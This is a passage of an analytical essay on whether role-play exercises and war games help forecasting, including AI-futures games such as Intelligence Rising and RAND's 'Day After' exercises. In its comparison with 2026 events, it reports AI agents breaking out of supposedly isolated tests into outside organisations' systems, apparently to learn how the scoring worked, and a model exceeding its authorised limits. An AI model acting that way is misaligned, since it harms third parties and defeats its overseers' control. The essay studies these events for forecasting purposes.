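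Carroll, Gregory and Tetlock all studied people who imagined events without acting them out with opponents. Green and Armstrong's role-thinking experiment suggests that this difference matters, since acting as the parties improved accuracy far more than thinking about them, which barely helped. An opponent who refuses an offer might also correct a player who had pictured the negotiation going smoothly. Playing might therefore improve people's probabilities even though imagining events makes them worse. But a day of emotional play might instead produce the same bias more strongly.

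It is hard to find published war games that recorded players' probabilities before and after play and then scored them. Most forecasts from exercises about AI can't be scored yet because the questions are still open. A convincing study would randomly assign people to play or to spend the same time reading and discussing the scenario, then ask both groups the same questions. It would need dozens of questions from many exercises, because thirty players forecasting the same border closure provide only one outcome to check.

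### Giving the game to forecasters

Another option is for players to act out the crisis and for people who didn't play, preferably with good forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities. The game then contributes questions and reasons instead of a probability.

In the border exercise, six of ten groups might close the border soon after the news report of a first death on their side. That report was an inject, so its arrival in every run says nothing about how likely a death is. The organisers could ask forecasters for three numbers: the chance of a death within two weeks (say 30%), the chance of closure if there is one (70%), and the chance of closure if there isn't (20%). The combined probability is

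0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%

This probability is well below the 60% of runs that ended in closure, because the script made the most alarming event certain. The game was still useful, since without it the forecasters might not have known to ask about the first death.

The American research organisation RAND has been developing ways to combine games with forecasting methods. Its April 2026 paper argues that adding forecasting methods to games can strengthen decision-making, learning and strategic assessment in US defence organisations, according to the summary reproduced in Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026). The summary includes no measurements of accuracy. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) make a similar case to intelligence analysts. They present forecasting as an addition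 to scenario planning and red team analysis (in which analysts take the adversary's point of view), not a replacement for either.

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have described the steps most fully, in a method they call integrated strategic forecasting. Analysts first agree on the decision they want to inform and write several scenarios. They break each scenario into the forces behind it, and those forces into observable signals. They turn the signals into questions with checkable answers, and keep the questions whose answers would most change the decision. A crowd of forecasters gives probabilities, and the analysts use them to revise the scenarios. When a question resolves surprisingly, the analysts re-examine their assumptions.

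RAND illustrates this with the question of how to position NATO forces in Poland. That leads to a forecasting question, whether Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, and then to smaller ones, such as how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. From 2024 to 2026, several thousand people answered such questions on RAND's platform, which has since closed.

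Role play is optional in this method, because analysts can write scenarios at a desk. RAND also suggests the reverse, using forecasts to develop scenarios for war games, which may be more valuable. Much of what went wrong in the pandemic exercises was in the script, and forecasters could have told the designers how likely a vaccine was within a year, or at least how uncertain that was.

RAND says its forecasting service can provide accuracy scores, but its description of the service gives none for the combined method. Testing whether the game helps would require two groups of forecasters to answer the same questions, one after seeing the scenario and the record of play, the other after seeing only the scenario. There is good reason to think that forecasters improve on players' raw probabilities, but without this comparison there is no evidence that the game makes their forecasts more accurate.

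### Whether anyone believes the result

A probability is useful only if the person who paid for it takes it seriously. Before giving talks about forecasting conflicts, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences how accurate they expected each method to be. The 77 people who gave usable answers included business school alumni, academics, police educators and people who managed conflicts for a living. Green told them that random picks would be right 28% of the time.

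| Method | Accuracy the audiences expected (median) | Accuracy over eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' unaided judgement | 30% | 31% |
| Simulated interaction with novices | 40% | 62% |
| Game theorists | 50% | 31% |

The audiences estimated the novices' accuracy almost exactly but were badly wrong about the other two methods, expecting game theorists to beat students acting out the conflict. Green excluded answers below 28%, so the medians leave out anyone who expected a method to do worse than chance. This probably raised the medians a little, but it can't explain why the audiences ranked the methods in the wrong order.

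Contact Energy's managers also chose game theory, the method people expect to work, even though role play has the better record. They dismissed a role play in which they had acted as their competitors, then turned to game theory, which, according to Green, they found to be "no help at all".

Military sponsors often trust games too much. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, reports that senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they once played in, and that realistic games can persuade them far more than models do. Some organisations have exploited this by changing a game's rules to influence the outcome or leaking results that helped their cause. Adding computer models doesn't necessarily fix this. An article in War on the Rocks warns that hidden assumptions in these models create an "illusion of precision" and make people overconfident in the results.

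Sponsors' confidence seems to depend on whether they played, how real the game felt and whether they liked the answer, none of which is a good guide to accuracy. In a *Naval War College Review* article quoted at length in *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Charles Gehrke describes more than a century of enthusiasm, disappointment and rediscovery in war gaming. He blames people who judge war games as forecasts, which he thinks the games can never be. Another cause may be that sponsors rarely decide beforehand how much a result should change their forecast. Before the role play, Contact's managers could have written down their own forecast of the electricity market and how much they would change it if the players behaved differently. They might still have rejected the result, but they would have had to explain why.

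## Exercises about advanced AI: design and results so far

Since 2017, researchers and officials have also role-played the arrival of AI systems far more capable than existing ones. These exercises have produced hardly any probabilities or dated predictions, so nobody can score them the way Green scored his disputes. But several events in 2026 resembled situations that players had acted out, so a rough comparison is possible.

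### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games. It grew out of a three-person role play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, which "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. One of the players, CSER researcher Shahar Avin, went on to develop the game with colleagues.

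In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) defended the method partly by citing Green and Armstrong's experiments. They argued that AI meets Armstrong's conditions for using role play, since they expected large changes and conflict between decision-makers. But they also wanted players to explore surprising futures, and suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. This is sensible, since real governments also do unlikely things, but it makes any single game a poor forecast.

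In the early games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened as a result. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns in these games because the scenarios varied so much.

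They therefore wrote rules for a structured game with four teams, usually the American government, the Chinese government and one large technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. More recent games have included OpenAI and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A game has four to six rounds, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour.

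Each team has scores for hard power (its military), soft power (its influence), cyber power and budget. In every round it describes two actions in its own words, such as bribing a rival's engineers or proposing a treaty, and may keep one of them secret. It also assigns its "AI talent" to research projects. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen.

Technical progress follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries lead to which. Players choose which research to pursue, but only from the discoveries the designers included. In the online version, one branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and another covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each branch has several levels, and at the fourth and last level a team can build "radically transformative AI", which means either AGI or a broad collection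 of AI services. Discoveries also unlock products and abilities. For example, an early language model unlocks automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power.

Dice then determine whether the research succeeds. In the version Avin and colleagues described, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. A later set of slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, counts a five or a six as a success, so each die has a one in three chance. If a single success is enough, a project with three units of talent has a 70% chance of succeeding (1 − (2/3)³), and a project with six has a 91% chance.

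A team wins by developing transformative AI safely, or by leading everyone else by three points in one of the four scores for a full round. Everybody loses if a measure called global stability falls to zero, or if any team builds transformative AI without enough safety research.

The facilitator has a lot of influence over the exercise. He rules on the freely worded actions, narrates the consequences, judges how safe an advanced AI system is and decides what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company. In the British handbook's terms, this is semi-rigid adjudication, because dice settle many of the outcomes but the facilitator decides what the teams must roll for.

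### Forty-three games, remembered by three facilitators

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Four were for AI companies, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who had all helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each independently listed answers to three questions, including which storylines and behaviours kept recurring. A colleague who had run none of the games then led a session in which the three sorted their answers into clusters.

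This method is reasonable for collecting experience but poor for measurement. The paper mostly uses phrases like "often" or "in most games" and seldom gives a count. The three facilitators had also exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had worked independently.

In the games they remember, the companies almost always raced one another when research was public. Companies spent much time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then cut corners on safety as they approached transformative AI. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Few games included an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party secretly broke it. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade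 Taiwan and seize its chip factories.

No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players in some games did pause development before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended without catastrophe.

### How much came from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues helpfully list the game rules connected with each pattern, so a reader can see which results the designers had made likely.

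| Recurring pattern | Rules or rulings that favoured it | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead unless governments act early; a government has two actions every two years | Governments often worked on misinformation while companies pursued transformative AI |
| Hacking is widespread | Cyber power is one of the four scores, and a large enough lead wins the game | Whom to hack, and whom to join in defence |
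| Elections disrupt American strategy | The US holds an election every two rounds, settled by dice | How the new president behaves |
| China nationalises companies more easily | The American government has to pass extra dice checks | Whether to try |
| Countries and their companies form blocs | The teams come from only two countries | Chinese teams planned together without instructions to do so |
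| Nobody delays at the end over safety | Deploying safe AI wins the game | Teams turned down an explicit offer to wait |

The slowness of governments was nearly built into the design. The designers intended companies to outrun any government that did not act early, and governments could take only two actions on AI in two years, far fewer than a real government could. Whether blocs formed depended more on the players, although they had few other possible allies.

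The players themselves refused to delay, but the game made refusing easy. By then a team had spent hours trying to win and, as in Rubel's naval games, the players would not have to live with the consequences.

The choice of players also affects the results. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI. Most players were European or American and felt more comfortable playing Western roles. Even American players were bad at switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The finding that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce AI risks is therefore mainly evidence of how Western AI specialists imagine the Chinese government.

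The game's best forecast was its rate of technical progress, which the designers scripted to be faster than their own median estimates. They did this partly to make players consider that progress might be fast, and partly because a shorter timeline kept the geopolitics familiar. By 2024 they found, "to our chagrin", that the faster rate had been surprisingly accurate. As with the coronavirus in Event 201, the designers chose this input, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the players could forecast. The designers also missed the importance of start-ups. They built the game around large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but small firms produced many of the most innovative systems.

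Playing and running the game can change people's minds. The first aim CSER lists for the game is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and CSER surveys players before and after they play. The facilitators report large changes in players' beliefs and say that they themselves became more worried about a war over AI. They may have learned something, or this may be the imagination effect that Carroll found in his election experiment.

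### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the standard format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set in the near future. They usually play senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They hear a briefing, discuss what to recommend to the president, and then hear a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened.

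In these tabletop exercises, the organisers write both briefings beforehand, and no opposing team plays China, an AI company or the AI itself. The players therefore produce advice, along with the questions they wanted answered before giving it. RAND has published results from three scenarios in *Infinite Potential*: Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

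| Scenario | Runs | Scripted inputs | Played outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support | Players who most feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's; those who most feared the technology favoured an understanding with China |
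| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later it turns out that uncontrolled AI agents did it | Players wanted faster attribution, ways to shut down selected systems, and a back channel to China |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning |

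The Robot Insurgency report gives the most detail. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. In the first half, nobody told them who was behind the attack, and they realised that the best responses to different possible attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise forces to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly.

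This result is useful for identifying what a government would need to find out first, but it isn't a forecast of what the government would do. Smith and colleagues record how many groups raised some of the topics, but not how many would have recommended each response, so their results don't include even the kind of count that ten runs of the border exercise would provide.

RAND doesn't present the exercises as forecasts. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift report, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The same is true of a full-day scenario exercise that CIGI, a Canadian research institute, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments immediately start to assess and address the most challenging scenarios.

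### AI 2027 and its grade

*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, drew on role play. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published it in April 2025, and it describes month by month how AI could overtake human abilities by the end of 2027. They say "more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different people" informed the scenario.

Organisers can also start from different assumptions. In one version, an American government that is unusually worried about AI, and unusually competent, leads an international agreement to pause development. Because the organisers wrote the pause into the scenario, it is not evidence that players would agree to one.

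*AI 2027* acknowledges the exercises but doesn't connect them to particular events in its story, so readers can't tell which predictions depended on them. The exercises could plausibly have helped with predicting decisions, such as China's theft of an American model or a company's choice between racing ahead and slowing down.

The technical predictions came from forecasting work that did not require role-play. Kokotajlo and colleagues published separate forecasts of computing power and of when AI would match the best programmers. They based the programming forecast partly on how quickly the length of tasks AI could complete had been growing. Romeo Dean, one of the four people who wrote the scenario, specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips.

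In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate was "more like 75%". At a steady 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's first 20 months would take about 31 months, and at 75% they would take about 27.

If the later figure covers the whole period since publication, progress must have sped up in 2026. Nine months at 65% of the predicted pace cover about 5.9 months of the scenario, and 15 months at 75% cover about 11.3. The last six months would then have covered about 5.4, or 90% of the predicted pace. This calculation is rough because both figures are rounded and one is preliminary.

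The grade is good for such a specific forecast, although the forecasters graded themselves. But it mainly measures how accurate the trend models were. The scenario places the theft and the choice between racing and slowing down in 2027, so a grade for 2025 can't show whether the exercises made those parts more accurate.

### The games compared with 2026

Several themes from these games appeared in the news in 2026. Intelligence Rising and the RAND exercises raised dozens of themes between them, so a few were bound to resemble later events. As with the pandemic exercises, it matters who introduced each theme that matched.

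In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

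Robot Insurgency, the obvious comparison, set its cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents in late 2025 or early 2026. But RAND's designers wrote that attack, and they chose the subject because experts already regularly discussed the danger. In 2024, OpenAI had reported that its o1 model got round a broken hacking test by exploiting a misconfigured part of the test system. The details also differed, as RAND's agents killed people and took over factories for unknown reasons, whereas METR concluded that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

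The players predicted more accurately who would be able to analyse such an attack. Many said that the government might depend on AI companies, because the companies employed most of the experts. OpenAI traced the actual attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The players' point was correct, but anyone who knew where AI specialists worked could have made it.

Intelligence Rising pointed to a different kind of break-in, since its players constantly hacked one another to steal research or sabotage a rival. The patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list do not include AI systems attacking outsiders on their own initiative during a test.

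A closer match came in September, when Reuters reported that the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, along with a regular dialogue on advanced AI. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players had said that a back channel to China about rogue AI would be helpful. They came up with this fairly specific idea themselves, but they were suggesting it rather than predicting it. The idea also wasn't new, since American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

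The dialogue fits the results of Intelligence Rising less well. Its facilitators found that when a Republican president succeeded a Democrat in the game, other countries could no longer rely on American agreements, and the game tended to end badly. The real dialogue began under a Republican who had succeeded a Democrat. One dialogue doesn't refute the pattern, and nobody yet knows whether the dialogue will last, but a forecaster who relied on the games would have thought it less likely to happen.

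Four days after that announcement, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Intelligence Rising's players had often created partnerships between the American government and companies, and their governments had usually reacted to problems instead of preventing them. The accord, signed after a summer of break-ins, fits that description, but almost any policy adopted in 2026 would too. Players rarely made audits a priority, so the games gave less warning of the outside auditors. Recent history was a better guide, because seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023 that included outside testing of their models.

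The pauses of 2026 are the most interesting comparison, because the players in Intelligence Rising made the relevant decisions themselves. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

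No team in 43 games delayed deployment over safety, so someone who knew only that result would probably not have expected any of this. The comparison isn't quite fair to the players, who were refusing to delay the technology that would win the game. OpenAI had already begun releasing another model when it held this one back, so it had much less to lose by waiting. The real test of whether a company would refuse as the players did would be one that believed it was about to build transformative AI and had a rival close behind.

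The earlier pauses in the games look more realistic now than when Gruetzemacher and colleagues called these cautious choices "perhaps less realistic", because companies have since made broadly similar choices. The match is loose, since the real pauses in August lasted weeks and a single round of the game covers two years. The real pauses were also foreseeable to some extent from companies' published policies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported, but paused anyway six months later.

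## Whether the evidence carries over to AI exercises

No one has published a hit rate for role-play exercises about advanced AI. Anyone who wants to use such an exercise as a forecast has to rely on experiments about other subjects, mainly Green's eight conflicts, so it matters how closely AI exercises resemble those experiments.

### What the tested conflicts had in common

Armstrong expects role play to help most when a few parties interact, when they are in conflict, and when they face a large change. The tested conflicts also shared some features that he doesn't list as conditions. The parties already existed and had known interests. Forecasters chose from a short list of about four options per conflict (31 across Green's eight conflicts). The question was usually about the next big decision the parties had to make.

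Role play did well where these features were present, but nobody has varied them one at a time, so they may not all be necessary. There is some evidence that two of them matter. Role play was no better than opinion polls at predicting political party conventions, which involve many sides. Green and Armstrong found that thinking about each side's position was far less accurate than acting it out. But direct interaction isn't always needed, since the Panalba boards did well without an opponent.

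| Condition | Tested conflicts | Intelligence Rising | RAND's "Day After" exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Usually two sides, sometimes with a mediator | Four teams | One, the American government |
| Real roles with known interests | Existing people and organisations | Existing governments and companies, played up to 12 years ahead | Existing government posts |
| Direct interaction | Yes | Yes, but a facilitator rules on many of the results | Only between advisers on the same side |
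| Short list of decisions | Three to six options | Two freely worded actions per team in each round | Open discussion |
| Near date | The parties' next big decision | 8 to 12 years of events | An immediate response, but to an invented crisis |

Neither AI exercise meets all five conditions. The RAND exercises lack an opponent, which is probably the more serious gap. Intelligence Rising has opponents but covers far more decisions over a far longer period. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as primarily a teaching exercise that is also useful for exploring plausible futures, and its designers did not build it to produce a hit rate.

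### AI disputes that resemble the tested ones

The evidence is most likely to carry over to exercises about a single decision. Suppose an AI model fails a safety test a month before its launch. The safety staff want to hold it back, the sales staff want to ship it, and the company's leaders have to choose. This is quite similar to the Zenith Investment case, in which steel company managers competed for resources and status while deciding whether to buy new plants. Students playing those managers reached the decision the real managers had made 59% of the time.

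Panalba is an even closer match, because the company had to decide whether to keep selling a product that a regulator considered unsafe. The role-playing boards predicted its decision much better than people's personal views did. AI experts might likewise be wrong if asked what a company would do after a failed safety test. Armstrong thinks experts are probably better at identifying what should happen than what will happen.

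A bargain between two governments over, for example, data centre inspections would resemble the Water Dispute. Iraq and Syria were massing troops on their border when Saudi Arabia called them together to negotiate, and nine of the ten groups of students who role-played the talks reached the real outcome. This is only one conflict, but it shows that students can sometimes play hostile governments well.

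The technology may not matter much. Students could play Zenith's managers without knowing how to make steel, and people at AI companies presumably also argue about money, blame and competitors. This is an inference, but it gets some support from the variety of conflicts Green studied, which ranged from a museum occupation to a football strike.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Green interviewed the main people involved in the Nurses Dispute and Personal Grievance, but someone writing a briefing about an AI company usually can't interview the main people there or see its internal test results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that people who rely on public information about AI development probably have a limited or flawed picture of it.

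Green's results suggest that this problem needn't make the forecasts useless. He and Armstrong based four of the conflict descriptions (Artists Protest, the 55% Pay Plan, Telco Takeover and the Water Dispute) mainly on press reports and other published sources. Role players averaged 55% accuracy on these, compared with 25% for random picks. They averaged 71% on the two conflicts where Green had interviewed the participants. Six conflicts are too few to show that interviews helped, but published information was evidently enough for forecasts well above chance.

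Organisers could also make AI exercises more like the tested conflicts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that narrower games about specific risks may be the most useful kind for policymakers. Such games could be short and cheap. Armstrong cites a study that found few differences between elaborate and simple role plays of meetings between doctors and patients, and he would rather spend money on more runs than on more elaborate ones. Organisers could hold several one-hour role plays of a current dispute instead of one day-long game about the next decade.

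### Where the resemblance ends

The evidence transfers much less well to long scenarios. Rubel cites John Hanley, who classifies problems by what is unknown about them. Under "strategic indeterminacy", everyone knows the starting conditions, and the competing players' choices determine the result. Under "structural indeterminacy", people don't understand important parts of the problem well enough to define it in those terms. Green's conflicts mostly fit the strategic description, while a game about AI in 2035 fits the structural one. Rubel thinks games suit poorly understood problems, but only for indicating what is possible.

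Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so designers usually script the pace, as they scripted the death rates in pandemic exercises. Other assumptions can matter as much. In the AI game with an unusually cautious and competent American government, the humans won easily. When the organisers gave those qualities to China instead, the AIs won easily. A player attributed this partly to America's lead in computing power, which left China with little to offer in a deal. These were single games, so luck may have played a part, but the organisers' choice of which government to make cautious and competent may well have decided who won.

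Errors also accumulate over a long scenario. If role play gets each major decision right 62% of the time, it has about a 9% chance of getting five in a row right. That figure is too pessimistic for broad outcomes, because different decisions can lead to the same outcome. If companies race each other in nearly every game whatever the governments do, "the companies will race" is a much safer forecast than any detailed account of how they will do so.

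The parties themselves may change. The union and the hospital managers in the Nurses Dispute already existed, and everyone knew what they wanted. A player acting for an AI company in 2033 doesn't know who will run it, what the law will allow, or whether it will still exist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that such changes were hard to capture in their game, even over four years. Their examples are Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI and the rise of companies that promote open models, such as Mistral.

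Players in AI exercises often know what worries the designers, and many already share those worries. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, somebody championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this could reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain influence. They also admit that facilitators who helped design the game push its story in particular directions. A student playing a union negotiator in one of Green's role-plays probably had much less idea of what Green hoped to see.

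Instructions to players could reduce this problem or at least reveal it. Armstrong cites a 1984 study showing that outcomes can differ substantially depending on whether people act as they themselves would in the role or as they think the real person would. A player worried about AI might delay a launch under the first instruction and approve it under the second. Armstrong recommends running some sessions with each instruction and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

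The least familiar problem is that an AI system may itself be one of the parties. In some exercises, a person plays the AI and draws its goals at random from a set of harmful, harmless and mixed goals. There is no known evidence that people can reproduce an AI's behaviour this way. A student can imagine wanting a pay rise or fearing a strike, but has no comparable experience of being an AI. A person playing the agents that broke into Hugging Face might never have thought of their apparent motive, which was to learn how the test was scored. Players can also make an AI too capable. After one game in which the AIs gained power by persuading people, a participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

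A language model could play the AI instead. This would work well for a dispute involving that same model, although the model might behave differently if it recognised the situation as a game. It wouldn't help much with a more advanced future system.

On balance, Green's results are a reasonable basis for trying role play on near-term disputes between people, including disputes about AI, but they give almost no reason to trust a ten-year scenario. Even for near-term AI disputes, a direct test would be much more convincing than arguing that they resemble the disputes Green studied.

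### A test with ten pending decisions

In 2005, Green called for more research on conflicts that were still unresolved, and there are now plenty of these in AI. Someone with no stake in the result could choose ten decisions due within the next six months, such as whether OpenAI will release the model it shelved in September, what the United States and China will agree to in their new dialogue, and whether a company that has paused its training will resume it.

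The ten decisions should involve different companies and governments. If five concerned releases by one company, a single accident could delay all five, and they would provide little more evidence than one decision. The organiser should also avoid questions where "nothing happens" is almost certain, because both methods would get them right.

For each decision, a writer prepares a one-page briefing and a fixed list of options, and publishes both before anyone plays. The list has to cover every possibility, if necessary by including "something else". Players can't remember the outcome of a pending decision, but they may have strong feelings about a well-known company, so half of the groups could get a briefing with the real names and the other half a disguised version.

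Ten groups act out each decision, and each group plays only one. With five players per group, this takes 500 people for about an hour each. Based on Green's estimate, the whole test would need about 500 hours of expert time, mostly for writing the briefings.

On the same days, a panel of forecasters with good track records reads the same briefings and gives probabilities for the same options. The organiser averages their answers. The forecasters shouldn't see the role plays or look up further news, because extra information would make the comparison unfair. They would probably be harder to beat than the students and game theorists in Green's experiments, who weren't chosen for their forecasting records.

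Suppose the options for the shelved model are a full release, a release to selected customers, and no release by the deadline. Of the ten groups, one chooses the full release, six the release to selected customers, and three no release. The organiser adds one to each count before converting the counts into percentages, so that no option gets 0% just because none of the ten groups chose it. The forecasters think no release is most likely.

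| | Full release | Selected customers | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play forecast | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Forecasters' average | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Role-play Brier score if this happens | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Forecasters' Brier score if this happens | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Role play would win this comparison if the company released the model to selected customers, and the forecasters would win if it released nothing.

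After all ten decisions, the organiser counts the wins and applies a sign test, which uses the same coin-toss reasoning as the calculation for Green's eight conflicts. If each comparison were a coin toss, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of wins and losses. One has ten wins for role play, ten have nine, and 45 have eight. The chance of nine or more wins is 11 ÷ 1,024, or 0.011. The chance of eight or more is 56 ÷ 1,024, or 0.055, which is just above the usual 5% limit, so role play would have to win at least nine of the ten comparisons to pass.

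Role play could easily fail this standard even if it is the better method. If it won 80% of such comparisons in the long run, it would have only a 38% chance of winning at least nine out of ten. With 20 decisions, it would need 15 wins and would have about an 80% chance of getting them. Twenty decisions would therefore be much better if someone could pay for them. With only ten, seven or eight wins should lead to a larger test, not to the conclusion that role play doesn't work.

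The organiser should also publish the average Brier scores, because the sign test counts narrow and large wins equally. It would also be worth scoring a forecast that gives every option an equal chance, because if neither role play nor the forecasters could beat that baseline, it would hardly matter which of them won.

### What the test would leave unsettled

Nine wins would be a good reason to use role play for the next dispute over a release or an international agreement, but only weak evidence about long scenarios. Each briefing would describe today's technology, so the test wouldn't show what happens when designers guess wrong about future progress. Each role play would end after one decision, so errors couldn't accumulate. The parties would be existing people and organisations, and in most cases none would be an AI.

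Old games could provide a rough test of the longer scenarios. The 17 report forms from Intelligence Rising describe the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages of each game. If a game played in 2020 began in that year, its first three two-year rounds covered a period that has now almost passed. People who had never seen the game could break those descriptions into separate claims and compare their accuracy with that of a simple forecast that 2020's trends would continue. Because the games cover the same few years, they would not be 17 independent tests, and the designers scripted the rate of technical progress in all of them. But the facilitators wrote many of the forms before they could have known how events would turn out.
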